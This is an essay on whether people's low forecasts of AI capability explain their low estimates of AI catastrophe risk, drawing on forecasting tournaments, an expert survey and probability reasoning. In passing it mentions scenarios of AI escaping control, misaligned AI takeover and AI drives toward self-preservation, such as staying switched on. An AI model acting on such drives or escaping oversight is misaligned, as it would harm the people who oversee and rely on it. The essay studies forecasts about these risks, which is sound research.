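# Coherent belief or motivated reasoning: why low AI capability forecasts go with low AI risk estimates

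## The correlation and the two explanations for it

Researchers and forecasters disagree about how capable artificial intelligence (AI) will become, how soon, and whether it could cause a catastrophe as bad as human extinction. Those who expect less from AI generally seem to rate its dangers lower. One explanation is that the low risk estimate follows from the low capability forecast, since most of the feared outcomes require a very powerful AI. Another is that some people would rather not take the risk seriously, and doubting the technology gives them a convenient reason not to.

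Two invented people, Nora and Paul, reach the same estimates in opposite orders. Nora builds warehouse robots and has spent fifteen years watching machines fail at tasks like picking up a bag of oranges. Long before anybody mentioned AI risk to her, she had concluded that a machine able to do nearly everything a person can do was a long way off. She gives it a 10% chance by 2050. When a colleague explains how such a machine might escape human control, she finds the story fairly plausible and thinks it would happen about one time in ten if the machine were built, so she puts the chance of catastrophe at 1%. Paul, who sells AI software, hears the same story, dislikes it at once, and decides that the chance of catastrophe can't be more than 1%. When someone asks what would stop a system cleverer than its makers, he has no good answer, so he says that nobody is going to build one. Over the next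 few months he reads a lot about chatbots that miscount letters, skips the articles about progress, and settles on a 10% chance by 2050.

If Nora and Paul fill in the same survey, they will give the same two numbers, and quite possibly the same explanation underneath.

Nora and Paul both doubt that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive work, is near. Researchers define AGI differently, and their estimates depend on the definition. Nora and Paul's 10% is a capability forecast, or P(C), which is the probability that AI reaches a stated level of ability by a stated date. Their 1% is a risk estimate, or P(R), which is the probability that AI causes a stated catastrophe by a stated date. Nora also gives a conditional risk, or P(R|C), of 10%, which is the probability of the catastrophe if the capability arrives. Paul never thought about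 his conditional risk, but his other two numbers imply that it is at most 10%.

### Nora's reasoning and Paul's

Nora's case illustrates coherence, which means that a person's probabilities are consistent with each other under the rules of probability. An extinction that only AGI could cause can't be more probable than AGI, so someone who gives AGI a 10% chance has to give that kind of extinction at most 10%, whatever they think about AI companies or safety research. If fair-minded people differed only in how fast they expected AI to improve, their capability forecasts and risk estimates would correlate strongly, and explaining this would not require psychology. Coherent probabilities can still be wrong, and Nora could be badly wrong about robots.

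Paul's case is one of motivated reasoning, which means forming a belief partly because one wants it to be true, whether or not one notices. Psychologists call the wish to reach a particular conclusion a directional motive, and distinguish it from the wish to be accurate. Paul could be honest and intelligent and still reason this way, because nobody knows when AGI will arrive, serious experts disagree, the field has a long record of failed predictions, and his own forecast won't be tested for decades. Denying that AGI is coming also lets him sound level-headed without having to argue about control, incentives and regulation. Some writers have accused AI researchers of doing this. People who worry about AI can do it too, since someone whose salary or friendships depend on AI being dangerous has a reason to find short timelines convincing.

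Suppose an observer is undecided between the two explanations for a particular sceptic (this starting belief is the observer's prior), and then learns that the sceptic gives low numbers to both questions. How much the observer's belief should change depends on the likelihood, which is how probable the answers are under each explanation. They are quite probable under both, so the belief should change little. The explanations are observationally equivalent, meaning that they predict the same data, so the data can't be used to tell which is right. They are also harder to tell apart because both can be true of one person, as when Nora has good reasons for her forecast and is also glad of it.

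### The 2022 forecasting tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) can help show how strong the correlation is, because its participants forecast both AI progress and AI catastrophe. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it from June to October 2022. According to a post Rose Hadshar wrote with the institute, the 169 participants were 80 superforecasters, who are generalists who had been highly accurate in short-range forecasting tournaments, and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers.

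Ezra Karger, an economist who helped run the tournament, described its four stages in a 2024 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. Participants first forecast alone. Superforecasters and experts then worked in separate teams, then in mixed teams, and finally read what other teams had written. The organisers paid prizes for useful written reasoning. For questions that nobody can score for decades, they rewarded people for predicting the other forecasters' answers.

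| Median forecast, October 2022 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| First "advanced AI" system | 2060 | 2046 (9 people) |
| AGI by 2050 | 20.5% | 46% (5 people) |
| AGI by 2100 | 74.8% | 87% (5 people) |
| AI catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% (30 people) |
| AI extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% (29 people) |

The capability figures come from a companion post by Hadshar on AI timelines. "Advanced AI" meant a single system that could pass a two-hour Turing test against judges trying to expose it, answer questions across many fields, solve interview-level programming problems, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from at most 100 hours of play. For AGI, the organisers asked whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say that it existed. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000.

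The AI experts expected AI sooner than the superforecasters did and rated its risk higher, which fits the usual correlation. But the two groups differed much more on extinction than on AGI. For 2100, the experts' probability of AGI was about 1.2 times the superforecasters', while their probability of extinction was about eight times as high. For 2050, their probability of AGI was a little over twice the superforecasters', while their probability of extinction was nearly forty times as high (1.1% against 0.03%). If the groups had differed only in P(C), the ratios for AGI and extinction should have been roughly similar. Timing could explain some of the gap, since an AGI built in 2045 has longer to do damage before 2100 than one built in 2090. But most of it probably reflects different views on how dangerous AGI would be once it existed.

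Both explanations have trouble accounting for this. Nora and Paul each combine a low risk estimate with a low capability forecast, but most of the superforecasters did not. They gave AGI a 75% chance of arriving by the end of the century and still put the chance of extinction below 0.5%. The comparison is shaky, however, because only five AI experts answered the AGI question and 29 answered the extinction question, so the experts' medians come from largely different people.

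The written reasoning from the tournament is mixed in the same way. One team argued that "a catastrophe at this magnitude would likely only occur if we have AGI", and added that many experts doubt whether current methods lead to AGI. This is almost exactly Nora's inference, but Paul would have written the same thing. However, Hadshar sorts the teams' arguments into six questions, and only two, whether advanced AI arrives in time and whether it arrives suddenly, concern the pace of AI. The rest are about what happens afterwards. Forecasters with low estimates argued that killing people in very remote places would be difficult and hardly worth the effort for an AI, that humans would defend themselves, and that governments would regulate AI or keep it away from critical systems.

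Karger thought that economic growth might explain part of the gap. The groups were fairly close on tests of skill. The AI experts expected an AI to have written three *New York Times* bestsellers by 2038, and the superforecasters expected this by 2050. But the experts gave a 25% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in a single year before 2100, while the superforecasters gave just under 3%. On this view, both groups expected skilled AI, but the experts expected it to change the world much faster. If so, "capability" in P(C) should mean power in the world rather than performance on tests, and the correlation with risk would look stronger. But the 25% came from only five people. In the institute's survey of participants after the tournament, 23 AI experts answered the same question, and their median was 5%.

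Participants in that later survey also gave a probability for "transformative AI" by 2070, which the institute defined as the same burst of growth. The AI experts' median was 15% and the superforecasters' was 3.8%. For a burst of growth by 2100, the medians were 5% and 3%. A burst of growth before 2070 is also one before 2100, so a coherent person cannot give the longer period the lower probability, and a group of coherent people cannot have a lower median for it. The same number of people answered each question, and presumably they were the same people, so at least some of them contradicted themselves. Maybe they pictured something different when they read "transformative AI" than when they read a plain question about output. Nobody paid them for accuracy in this survey, which may have made them careless. Still, these were unusually practised forecasters, and the coherence explanation assumes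 that people's answers to related questions are consistent.

In January 2023, a third group, the small forecasting team Samotsvety, estimated a 63% chance of AGI by 2050, defining AGI as a system that could pass for a highly capable human with access to experts. According to a commenter on the *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines*, the team also estimated a 25% chance that misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, will take over by 2100, provided no other catastrophe comes before AI reaches a certain level. The superforecasters, the XPT's AI experts and Samotsvety rank in the same order on risk as on AGI by 2050. The order is different for AGI by 2100, because Samotsvety's 81% is lower than the AI experts' 87%. With only three groups, each using a different definition, this comparison is weak evidence either way.

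### Differences between groups and correlation across people

All the XPT comparisons so far are between groups. Suppose that most people in one profession put AGI at around 20% and catastrophe at around 1%, that most people in another put them at 60% and 10%, and that the two numbers are uncorrelated within each profession. Pooling the answers would still produce a clear positive correlation, even if nobody had inferred one belief from the other or adopted one to protect the other. People may have picked up both beliefs from their colleagues. The stories about Nora and Paul concern what happens in one person's head, so the relevant evidence is a correlation across individuals, ideally within a single group.

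The XPT offers one comparison of this kind, and it came out weak. Karger and his colleagues sorted participants by their estimates of AI risk, took the top third and the bottom third, and looked for short-run questions on which the two differed. They found surprisingly few. Even among the experts, he thought, people who disagreed about the cost of the largest AI training runs did not disagree much about risk. His explanation is that a flat line and an exponential curve look alike near the start, so two people can expect the same 2024 and a very different 2060. Later scoring was no more informative: accuracy on the short-run questions had almost no correlation with long-run risk estimates, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

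Karger's result doesn't necessarily count against motivated reasoning. A wish to dismiss the risk could lower distant capability forecasts without lowering near ones, because a forecast for 2024 can be checked within two years and a forecast for 2060 can't, which gives a person with a motive more room in the distant one. Nora's forecasts could also show this pattern without any such motive, for the reason Karger gave. He described the comparison in words, without a coefficient, and it covers only short-run questions. For the AGI dates and probabilities, Hadshar reports medians by group, so we can't tell whether the individual superforecasters with the longest timelines also had the lowest risk estimates.

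More suggestively, Karger observed that in the written debates the less concerned forecasters were more confident that progress would slow down, more hopeful about alignment (the work of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), and more confident that humans would not use risky systems. Coherence explains why someone who expects slow progress gives a low risk estimate. It doesn't explain why that person would also be optimistic about alignment, since how soon AGI comes and how hard it is to control are separate matters. A wish for the risk to be low could produce all three opinions, but so could a general belief that the world changes slowly and usually copes, which is not obviously a motive. Karger also warned that his account came from research assistants summarising millions of words, and it doesn't establish that the same individuals held all three opinions.

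The tournament probably understates how common people like Paul are, because it drew people willing to spend a long time on extinction risks. Participation could take about fifty hours, and Paul would probably have declined. Karger recalled three superforecasters who did decline, because they thought the experts were wrong about these risks and didn't expect to enjoy the work.

### A survey of AI experts

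*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey that asked AI experts directly about their beliefs. "P(doom)" is slang for a risk estimate. Field emailed 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and 111 responded. About two thirds of the respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry, and 9% were safety researchers, most of whom came from the fellowship programme that supported the survey. Field defined AGI as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, possibly with other advanced abilities.

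The respondents' answers formed two clusters. People with what Field calls the "controllable tool" view tended to agree that future AIs will have no goals of their own, that humans can always switch off a misbehaving AI, and that talk of catastrophe is overstated. People with the "uncontrollable agent" view expected advanced AI to develop drives towards self-preservation and thought that technical researchers should be concerned. Almost all of these views are about conditional risk, or how a powerful AI would behave, rather than when one will exist. Field does report a strong link between "timelines" and views on risk, but the word is misleading here because Field asked when humanity *should* build AGI, which is a preference and not a forecast.

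Two of the nine survey statements relate to capability. One was that AGI is "too far away to be worth worrying about", and 42% agreed. Field writes that this belief correlates highly with others, and plots the relationships in a chart without giving a coefficient in the text. But the statement combines a forecast about when AGI will arrive with a judgment about whether to worry. Someone who expects AGI in 2070 and thinks that well worth worrying about would disagree with it, and their answer would look the same as that of someone who expects AGI soon. So some of the correlation with low concern comes from the wording.

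The cleaner statement was that existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5, safety researchers averaged 3.57, academics 2.40 and people in industry 2.29. On whether catastrophic risks are overstated, the averages were 1.57, 3.27 and 3.57. The groups that agreed less with the first statement agreed more with the second, as expected, but this is again a difference between groups, and it depends mainly on about ten safety researchers who may well have chosen their careers because they were worried. Academics and industry staff fit the pattern less well on the other statement, that AGI is too far away. Industry respondents were slightly less inclined than academics to agree with it, but slightly more inclined to say that the risks are overstated.

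Field's own explanation for low concern is unfamiliarity with AI safety concepts. 63% of respondents had at most heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same sub-goals, such as staying switched on. Those who knew the idea better were less likely to call the risks overstated (correlation −0.23). Another concept, "scalable oversight", concerns supervising AI systems more capable than their supervisors. Of the respondents who knew it, 15% thought humans could always just turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others.

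So there may be a third person besides Nora and Paul, who rates the risk as low because nobody has explained it properly. The evidence for this is modest. A correlation of −0.23 accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers, and causation could easily run the other way, since worried people seek out the literature and people like Paul avoid it. Field also gave respondents a short passage to read, in most cases a warning about AI or other technology, and their opinions barely changed. A few minutes of reading can't teach much, but if ignorance were the main obstacle, it might have changed their opinions more.

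### What people argue about in public

In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) studied the question using arguments instead of survey answers. They took 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, an interview show with many AI researchers among its guests, and used several language models to break each guest's reasoning about AI risk into conclusions and premises. On existential risk, they found 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. They paired each optimist's argument with each pessimist's, checked whether both conclusions could be true, and identified the root disagreements, which are those that would remain even if the two speakers settled everything else.

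About 40% of the root disagreements were about causal claims, such as whether many well-behaved AI systems could contain a bad one. Another 26% were about forecasts, 19% about present facts, and 11% about values. Forecasts made up only about 11% of the premises, so speakers disagreed about them far more than their share of the premises would suggest.

The category that makes up a quarter of the disagreement covers any claim about the future, including the claim that everybody will have a clever AI assistant to screen out manipulation, so that quarter is not all about whether AGI is coming. Doubts about capability also appear among the causal arguments, where ten speakers on the optimistic side relied on there being no credible near-term path to superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability). That argument for optimism is common but far from the only one. Koçak and colleagues say they make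 no claim about why speakers argue as they do, and that the reasoning people express may differ from the reasoning that led them to their opinions. If Nora and Paul both appeared on the podcast, the method would extract the same chain of premises from each.

### People who don't fit the pattern

The AI researcher Yann LeCun has argued about both capability and risk. Field cites a 2023 post in which he put his P(doom) below 1%. In his appearance in episode 416 of the podcast, as Koçak and colleagues coded it, he expected superintelligence to emerge gradually, with time to fix problems on the way. He also expected people's own AI assistants to protect them from hostile ones, and breakthroughs to spread too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting advantage. These are reasons for a low P(R|C). They don't assume that powerful AI will never arrive, and he could still hold them if he changed his mind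 about how soon it was coming.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's estimates fall in between. In the figures that Hadshar reproduces, he gave a 65% chance that by 2070 it would be possible and affordable to build AI systems capable enough to be dangerous in the way he describes. He multiplied this by the probabilities of further steps, such as people deploying systems with faulty goals, and arrived at about 5% for existential catastrophe, or roughly 8% if the technology becomes feasible. He is much more worried than the superforecasters, but he still thinks that the capability will probably arrive and that humanity will very likely survive it.

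A clearer example is a group of eleven AI sceptics whom the Forecasting Research Institute recruited for a follow-up project in spring 2023, described in *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. Karger told 80,000 Hours that these sceptics gave a 90% chance that AI would outperform humans in at least 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, while the worried group gave 88%. The sceptics still put the risk by 2100 at around 0.1%, so their low estimate did not come from a belief that powerful AI would fail to arrive this century.

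It is harder to find people who combine low expectations of AI with a high risk estimate. Coherence partly explains this, because someone who thinks AGI is unlikely can't coherently think a catastrophe from it is likely, though they can still fear something else. In Field's survey, 42% said AGI was too far off to worry about and 77% said technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. If the same people answered both questions, at least 19% of them agreed with both statements. Anonymous comments in the survey suggest what some of them may have had in mind, although the two respondents described here gave no probabilities. One doubted that neural networks could ever produce AGI but worried about people putting a neural network in direct control of a vehicle. Another thought the biggest misconception was that catastrophe would come from a rogue AI, when it could come from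 fake news, growing inequality and autonomous weapons that make war more likely.

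## What coherent probabilities imply about capability and risk

Nora reached her risk estimate by multiplying. A 10% chance of AGI, times a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe if it arrives, makes 1%. She left out any catastrophe that AI might cause without AGI. The full formula includes it:

P(R) = P(C) × P(R|C) + P(not C) × P(R|not C)

Out of 1,000 equally likely futures, Nora's numbers imply that AGI arrives in 100 and that a catastrophe follows in 10 of those. The other 900 have no AGI, but a weaker AI might still help someone make a pathogen or contribute to an accidental war. If a catastrophe of this kind happens in 3 of the 900, the total is 13 in 1,000, or 1.3%. Every future either has AGI by the chosen date or doesn't, so the sum counts each catastrophe exactly once.

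P(C) and P(not C) must add up to 100%, but P(R|C) and P(R|not C) need not, because they are conditional on different futures. P(R|C) depends on what would happen once AGI existed, such as whether its makers could control it and whether people would notice trouble in time. P(R|not C) is the risk from AI that falls short of AGI. It is zero if only AGI could cause the catastrophe in question, but surveys often ask about AI in general.

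The usual argument for obeying the formula is about betting. *Inference in Conditional Probability Logic* (Pfeifer and Kleiter, 2006) uses the mathematician Bruno de Finetti's definition of coherence, under which a person's probabilities are coherent if nobody can use them to set up a combination of bets on which the person is sure to lose money. Suppose someone gives AGI a 10% chance and a catastrophe caused by AGI a 15% chance, and will buy or sell bets at those odds. A bookmaker buys from them, for £10, a ticket that pays £100 if AGI arrives, and sells them, for £15, a ticket that pays £100 if AGI causes a catastrophe. The person is now £5 down and can't win it back. If AGI causes a catastrophe, the two £100 payments cancel out. If AGI arrives and does no harm, the person owes the bookmaker another £100, and if AGI never arrives, neither ticket pays.

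### Two people who agree about the danger of AGI

Ines and Tom, also invented, both think that AGI would bring a 20% chance of catastrophe and that weaker AI would bring none. Ines gives AGI a 90% chance by 2100 and Tom gives it 9%, so her risk estimate is 18% and his is 1.8%. This tenfold difference can arise without either of them being biased. They could agree about every question of control, incentives and regulation, and if Tom became convinced that AGI was coming, he would be about as worried as Ines.

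Tom's low risk estimate depends on assuming, as he and Ines both do, that weaker AI is harmless. Without that assumption, "AGI isn't coming, so there will be no catastrophe" commits the fallacy of denying the antecedent. Pfeifer and Kleiter work out how probable the conclusion of such an argument can be when its premises are uncertain. Applied to Tom's 9% and 20%, their rule allows any risk estimate from 1.8% to 92.8%, because neither number limits the probability of a catastrophe without AGI. If Ines and Tom both gave weaker AI a 1% chance of causing a catastrophe, their risk estimates would be 18.1% and 2.7%, and the ratio between them would fall from ten to less than seven.

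Joe Carlsmith's estimate has the same structure with more steps. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), he starts with a 65% chance that dangerously capable AI systems will be feasible by 2070. He then gives an 80% chance that there will be strong incentives to build them, and 40% that safe ones will be much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive. He gives 65% that some will seek power in ways that do over a trillion dollars of damage, 40% that this will grow until humanity has permanently lost power, and 95% that such an outcome would be an existential catastrophe. The last five numbers multiply to about 8%, which is his P(R|C), and all six multiply to about 5%.

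Carlsmith invites readers with different forecasts to replace his 65% with their own. Somebody who puts 6.5% there and accepts everything else gets 0.5%. He also says that his product is a lower bound, partly because systems below his capability threshold might seek power too, and he would add a percentage point or two for scenarios outside his premises. (In a note from May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.)

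### How much of a gap capability can explain

Two people's risk estimates can also differ for reasons entirely unrelated to their capability forecasts. Suppose Leila and Victor both give AGI an 80% chance of arriving by 2100, but Leila thinks it would have a 25% chance of causing a catastrophe and Victor thinks 0.5%. If neither sees any risk from weaker AI, Leila's overall risk estimate is 20% and Victor's is 0.4%, a fiftyfold difference.

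So coherence doesn't merely predict that low capability forecasts go with low risk estimates. It also predicts how large the effect should be. Rearranging the formula gives

P(R) = P(R|not C) + P(C) × [P(R|C) − P(R|not C)]

The difference in square brackets is how much AGI adds to the risk. If two people agree on both conditional risks, the gap between their risk estimates equals the gap between their capability forecasts times this difference. Ines and Tom are 81 percentage points apart on AGI and both think AGI adds 20 points of risk, so they are 16.2 points apart on catastrophe. The difference can't exceed 100 points, so a gap in capability forecasts can't account for a larger gap in risk estimates. If two groups are 20 points apart on AGI and 15 points apart on catastrophe, the capability gap accounts for the whole risk gap only if AGI adds 75 points of risk, which is an extremely pessimistic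 view.

The medians from the 2022 forecasting tournament give a rough idea of how much AGI forecasts affect extinction estimates in practice. The superforecasters put AGI by 2100 at 74.8% and extinction from AI at 0.38%, while the AI experts put them at 87% and 3%. Suppose only AGI could cause the extinction. If the superforecasters had adopted the experts' AGI forecast but kept their own probability of extinction given AGI, their extinction estimate would have risen from 0.38% to about 0.44%. If the experts had likewise adopted the superforecasters' AGI forecast, theirs would have fallen from 3% to about 2.6%. The disagreement about whether AGI will arrive this century therefore accounts for about 2% or 16% of the gap in extinction estimates, depending on which group changes its forecast. These figures are only illustrations, because medians from different people don't have to obey the formula.

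The answer can depend even more on whose AGI forecast changes. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues), the full report on the follow-up project with eleven sceptics, uses an invented pair, Alice and Bob, as an example. Alice puts the probability of AGI at 99% and of doom at 60%, while Bob puts both at 1%. They agree that doom would be 60% likely if AGI arrived, but Alice thinks it would be just as likely without AGI, whereas Bob puts it at 0.4% in that case. If Bob adopted Alice's AGI forecast, his risk estimate would rise to about 59%, closing nearly the whole gap. If Alice adopted Bob's, hers would stay at 60%. We can only say how much of a disagreement is about capability after checking that both people think AGI would make a similar difference to the risk.

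In a large group, the size prediction applies to the slope relating people's catastrophe estimates to their AGI estimates. Suppose that people's views on how dangerous AGI would be are unrelated to their views on whether it is coming, and that on average they think it would raise the probability of catastrophe by 20 percentage points. Then people who put the probability of AGI 10 points higher should, on average, put the probability of catastrophe about 2 points higher. A steeper slope could mean that people who doubt AGI is coming also tend to think it would be safe. Coherence allows that combination but doesn't predict it, so it would need another explanation. Motivated reasoning is only one possibility.

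### Risk by 2100 and risk with no end date

Most surveys ask about catastrophe by a particular year, which can make people seem to disagree about danger when they disagree about dates. Suppose Ines and Tom both think AGI has a 95% chance of arriving eventually, but Ines expects it this century and Tom thinks it will probably come in the next. Their estimates of the risk of catastrophe by 2100 are still 18% and 1.8%. But if they think a late AGI would be as dangerous as an early one, both put the risk with no end date at 19%.

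A later AGI might be safer if researchers used the extra decades to learn how to control it, but the delay doesn't guarantee this, and Tom would need a separate reason to believe it. The deadline also affects conditional risk. If AGI arrived in 2095 and took ten years to cause a catastrophe, the catastrophe would come too late to count toward the risk by 2100. So a person who expects AGI near the end of the century will give a lower P(R|C) for 2100 than one who expects it in 2040, even if they agree about how it would behave. Carlsmith says that his numbers are specific to 2070 and that a later deadline would raise them.

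Real forecasters disagreed much less when asked about a longer period. By the end of the follow-up project, the worried participants gave a 20% chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 and the sceptics gave 0.12%. When Rosenberg and colleagues asked about bad outcomes over the next thousand years, the medians were 40% and 30%. One sceptic said the picture would be very different in the 22nd, 23rd or 24th century, because AGI would take time to build, more time to become misaligned, and a long time to kill everybody. However, the thousand-year question also covered more outcomes, including AI halving the population or making people's lives very unhappy, which some forecasters may find much more plausible than extinction. So we can't tell how much of the agreement came from the longer period.

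The sceptics' view of capability is also more complicated than Tom's. They were about as confident as the worried group that AI would outperform humans at nearly all economically relevant work by 2100. But their median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, while the worried group's was 2045. The same forecasts can be described differently depending on what C means. If C means outperforming humans at that work, the two groups agree about capability and disagree about its consequences. If C means AI powerful enough to take over from humans, much of their disagreement is about capability.

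### Reasoning backwards from an unlikely catastrophe

So far the reasoning has run from capability to risk, but the formula works in the other direction too. The risk from weaker AI can't be negative, so P(R) is at least P(C) × P(R|C). Dividing by P(R|C) gives a ceiling on the capability forecast:

P(C) ≤ P(R) / P(R|C)

Someone who gives catastrophe a 1% chance, and thinks AGI would cause one half the time, must give AGI at most a 2% chance. Pfeifer and Kleiter derive the exact value when the risk without the capability is also known. If weaker AI poses a 0.5% risk in futures without AGI, this person must put the chance of AGI at about 1%.

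Paul reasoned in this way, though not very carefully. If he privately thinks AGI would be disastrous half the time, his 10% for AGI is five times too high to fit with his 1% for an AGI disaster. To keep the 1% and be coherent, he would have to become even more sceptical about AGI and lower his 10% to 2%.

A worried person can do the reverse. They might feel certain that the risk of catastrophe is 30%, think AGI would cause one 40% of the time, and see no danger in weaker AI. They then have to put the chance of AGI at 75%. If they took the 30% from the mood among their friends, their AGI forecast comes from that mood too.

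Backward inference can be sensible. Suppose a town plans to open a bridge next spring, and everyone agrees that the ferry would then probably close. In the autumn, the ferry company orders two new boats. A resident who knows nothing about building bridges can reasonably conclude that the bridge will be late, because the company has presumably asked how construction is going. The boat order gives the resident a reason to doubt that the ferry will close that doesn't depend on a belief about the bridge.

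Doubts about an AI catastrophe can have independent support too. Carlsmith says he has a sense that detailed visions of the future like his own are generally wrong, and tried to allow for this in his estimates. That doubt comes from the poor record of other predictions, so it doesn't assume that AGI is far off.

Such a doubt should usually lower someone's AGI forecast by less than the ceiling suggests. Take someone who gives AGI 60%, thinks it would cause a catastrophe half the time, and expects no catastrophe from weaker AI. Out of 100 futures, 30 have AGI and a catastrophe, 30 have AGI and no catastrophe, and 40 have neither. Suppose they then learn for certain that there will be no catastrophe, and learn nothing else. This rules out 30 futures, and 30 of the remaining 70 still contain AGI. The backward inference therefore does lower the AGI forecast, from 60% to 43%, but that is still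 far above 2%. Most of the change is in the risk of catastrophe given AGI, which falls from 50% to zero.

A good reason to doubt the catastrophe is therefore often a reason to think that people would survive AGI. To keep the conditional risk at 50% and cut the probability of AGI to 2%, a person needs evidence about AGI itself, just as the resident relied on the ferry company knowing something about the bridge. The superforecasters rated a catastrophe very unlikely but thought that AGI would probably arrive by 2100, so somebody who rejects a catastrophe because they trust the superforecasters should be lowering the conditional risk instead of the probability of AGI.

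The reasoning becomes circular when the doubt about the catastrophe has no support of its own. Suppose Paul's only objection to the catastrophe is that it sounds absurd, and he infers from this that AGI is unlikely. A month later someone asks why he isn't worried, and he replies that AGI is unlikely. He has now used his risk estimate and his capability forecast to justify each other, so he has given no reason for either. His numbers could still be coherent. One way to test for circularity is to ask him to defend his 1% without mentioning when AGI will arrive. Showing that he doubted the catastrophe first isn't enough, because the resident, whose reasoning wasn't circular, also doubted the ferry closure before doubting the bridge.

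### Coherence, accuracy and honesty

Coherence is easy to achieve, because anyone can choose a capability forecast and two conditional risks, each anywhere from 0% to 100%, and calculate the risk estimate that follows. Carlsmith tried low and high values for his premises and got totals from about 1% to about 40%. He also admits that his central estimate moves between 1% and 10% "depending on my mood". Any of these estimates can belong to a coherent set of beliefs, so a person who wants the risk to be low, or high, can choose one that suits them and still be coherent.

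Coherence also differs from accuracy, which is agreement with the facts. Hahn and Harris (2014), in *What Does It Mean to be Biased*, describe experiments from the 1960s in which people saw coloured chips drawn from a bag and judged whether the bag was mostly red or mostly blue. The participants changed their minds less than the evidence justified. But their judgments were more coherent than accurate, because they fitted the participants' own mistaken estimates of how such draws behave better than they fitted the true probabilities. The participants are unlikely to have had any stake in the colour of the chips.

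Motivated people can also have coherent beliefs. Hahn and Harris discuss a review by the psychologist Ziva Kunda, who concluded that a directional motive affects people's conclusions mainly through the evidence they gather and select. A conclusion can then be rational given the evidence a person considered, even though an outsider would call it biased. If the articles Paul chose to read were the only ones in the world, 10% might be a sensible forecast. Worried people can have the same problem. Carlsmith says the people he talks to most about AI risk are heavily selected for being concerned about it. Using the formula doesn't correct for this selection, because it only combines the numbers people put into it.

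The formula also requires single numbers, and people may not have them. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argues that uncertainty about AI comes mostly from ignorance rather than randomness, so probability isn't always the best tool. It gives the example of a die with one face that definitely has a star and three others that could have one. The chance of rolling a star is somewhere between one in six and four in six. Someone equally unsure about AI might only be able to say that AGI is between 5% and 60% likely and that its conditional risk is between 1% and 30%. If weaker AI poses no danger, their risk estimate lies anywhere from 0.05% to 18%. When they have to choose one number for a survey, they could choose a low one because of a motive, caution or habit.

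Honest people can also be incoherent, because probability is difficult. In three experiments on reasoning with uncertain premises, Pfeifer and Kleiter (2007) found that participants came much closer to coherent answers when reasoning from "if A then B" and "A" to "B" than when reasoning from "if A then B" and "not A" to "not B". The inference from "no AGI" to "no catastrophe" has the second form, so someone may get it wrong without wanting any particular answer.

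Even experienced forecasters make such mistakes. Rosenberg and colleagues print participants' reasons for changing their estimates. One sceptic had typed one in ten million instead of one in a million. Another noticed that they expected a 50% chance of changing their forecast within seven years, almost certainly upwards. A coherent forecast should equal the average of the forecasts its owner expects to hold later, so they multiplied theirs by ten. A third worked through Carlsmith's questions and got a probability about a hundred times smaller than the 0.2% they had estimated directly. They said they had been "hedging up", partly because they disliked forecasting 0%, and halved their direct estimate to 0.1%, still about fifty times the step-by-step figure. The step-by-step figure may be the faulty one, since Carlsmith warns that long chains can push the answer too low, because people hesitate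 to give any step a very high probability and find it hard to imagine that the earlier steps have happened.

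## How a wish to dismiss a risk could lower capability forecasts

Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, explains how Paul's wish about catastrophe could lead to a belief about AGI even if he was trying to be reasonable. She argues that people can't simply believe whatever they like. Someone who wants a particular conclusion tries to build a case for it that would persuade a dispassionate observer, and accepts the conclusion only if they succeed. But the wish influences which memories, facts and rules of inference come to mind. A student who hopes to do well at university may remember past successes more readily than failures, and come up with a theory about why people with their personality get good marks. The student feels objective because they don't think of the things they know that would support a gloomier view. People still often accept a conclusion they dislike when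 they meet strong arguments for it.

The argument that Paul dislikes has three premises: AI will match humans at nearly all cognitive work, people won't be able to control it reliably, and an uncontrolled AI of that kind could kill everybody. He can't answer the second, but he remembers that driverless cars came years later than promised, so he settles on doubting the first. From then on he holds evidence for the first premise to a higher standard than evidence against it. When a new model does well on a hard test, he reasonably asks whether the answers were in its training data, but when a chatbot does something stupid, he doesn't ask whether it was an old one. After a few months he has a lot of real evidence for a forecast of 10%. His 1% risk estimate now looks like a consequence of that forecast, and he explains it to people that way.

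The double standard has some experimental support. In a 1992 study by the psychologists Peter Ditto and David Lopez, people used a paper strip to test their saliva for an enzyme deficiency that the experimenters had invented. Those who got bad news took longer to accept the result and were more likely to repeat the test. Expertise may not protect people much against this bias. The legal scholar Dan Kahan writes in *What is Motivated Reasoning?* that wishes can influence slow, deliberate analysis as well as gut reactions, and that some researchers have found this in expert scientists.

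A wish to be accurate can reduce bias. Kunda reviews experiments in which people who expected to justify their judgments to others thought more carefully and showed less bias. But in the psychologist Philip Tetlock's studies, this expectation helped only if people had it before they saw the evidence. If the same holds for forecasts, asking Paul to write out his reasons now would be too late to help, because he has already done his reading.

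### Little's model of linked beliefs

The political scientist Andrew Little (2019), in *The Distortion of Related Beliefs*, turned the conflict between the two kinds of motive into a formula. A person sees some evidence, s, and chooses the set of conclusions, θ, that maximises

log f(θ|s) + v(θ)

The first term measures plausibility, since f(θ|s) is how probable a reasoner without any wishes would find those conclusions after seeing the evidence. The second term, v(θ), is how much the person values holding them. If v is the same for every conclusion, the person picks the most plausible set. Otherwise they give up some plausibility for conclusions they like better. Little thinks this calculation approximates any process in which both motives influence the conclusions, not that people literally do it.

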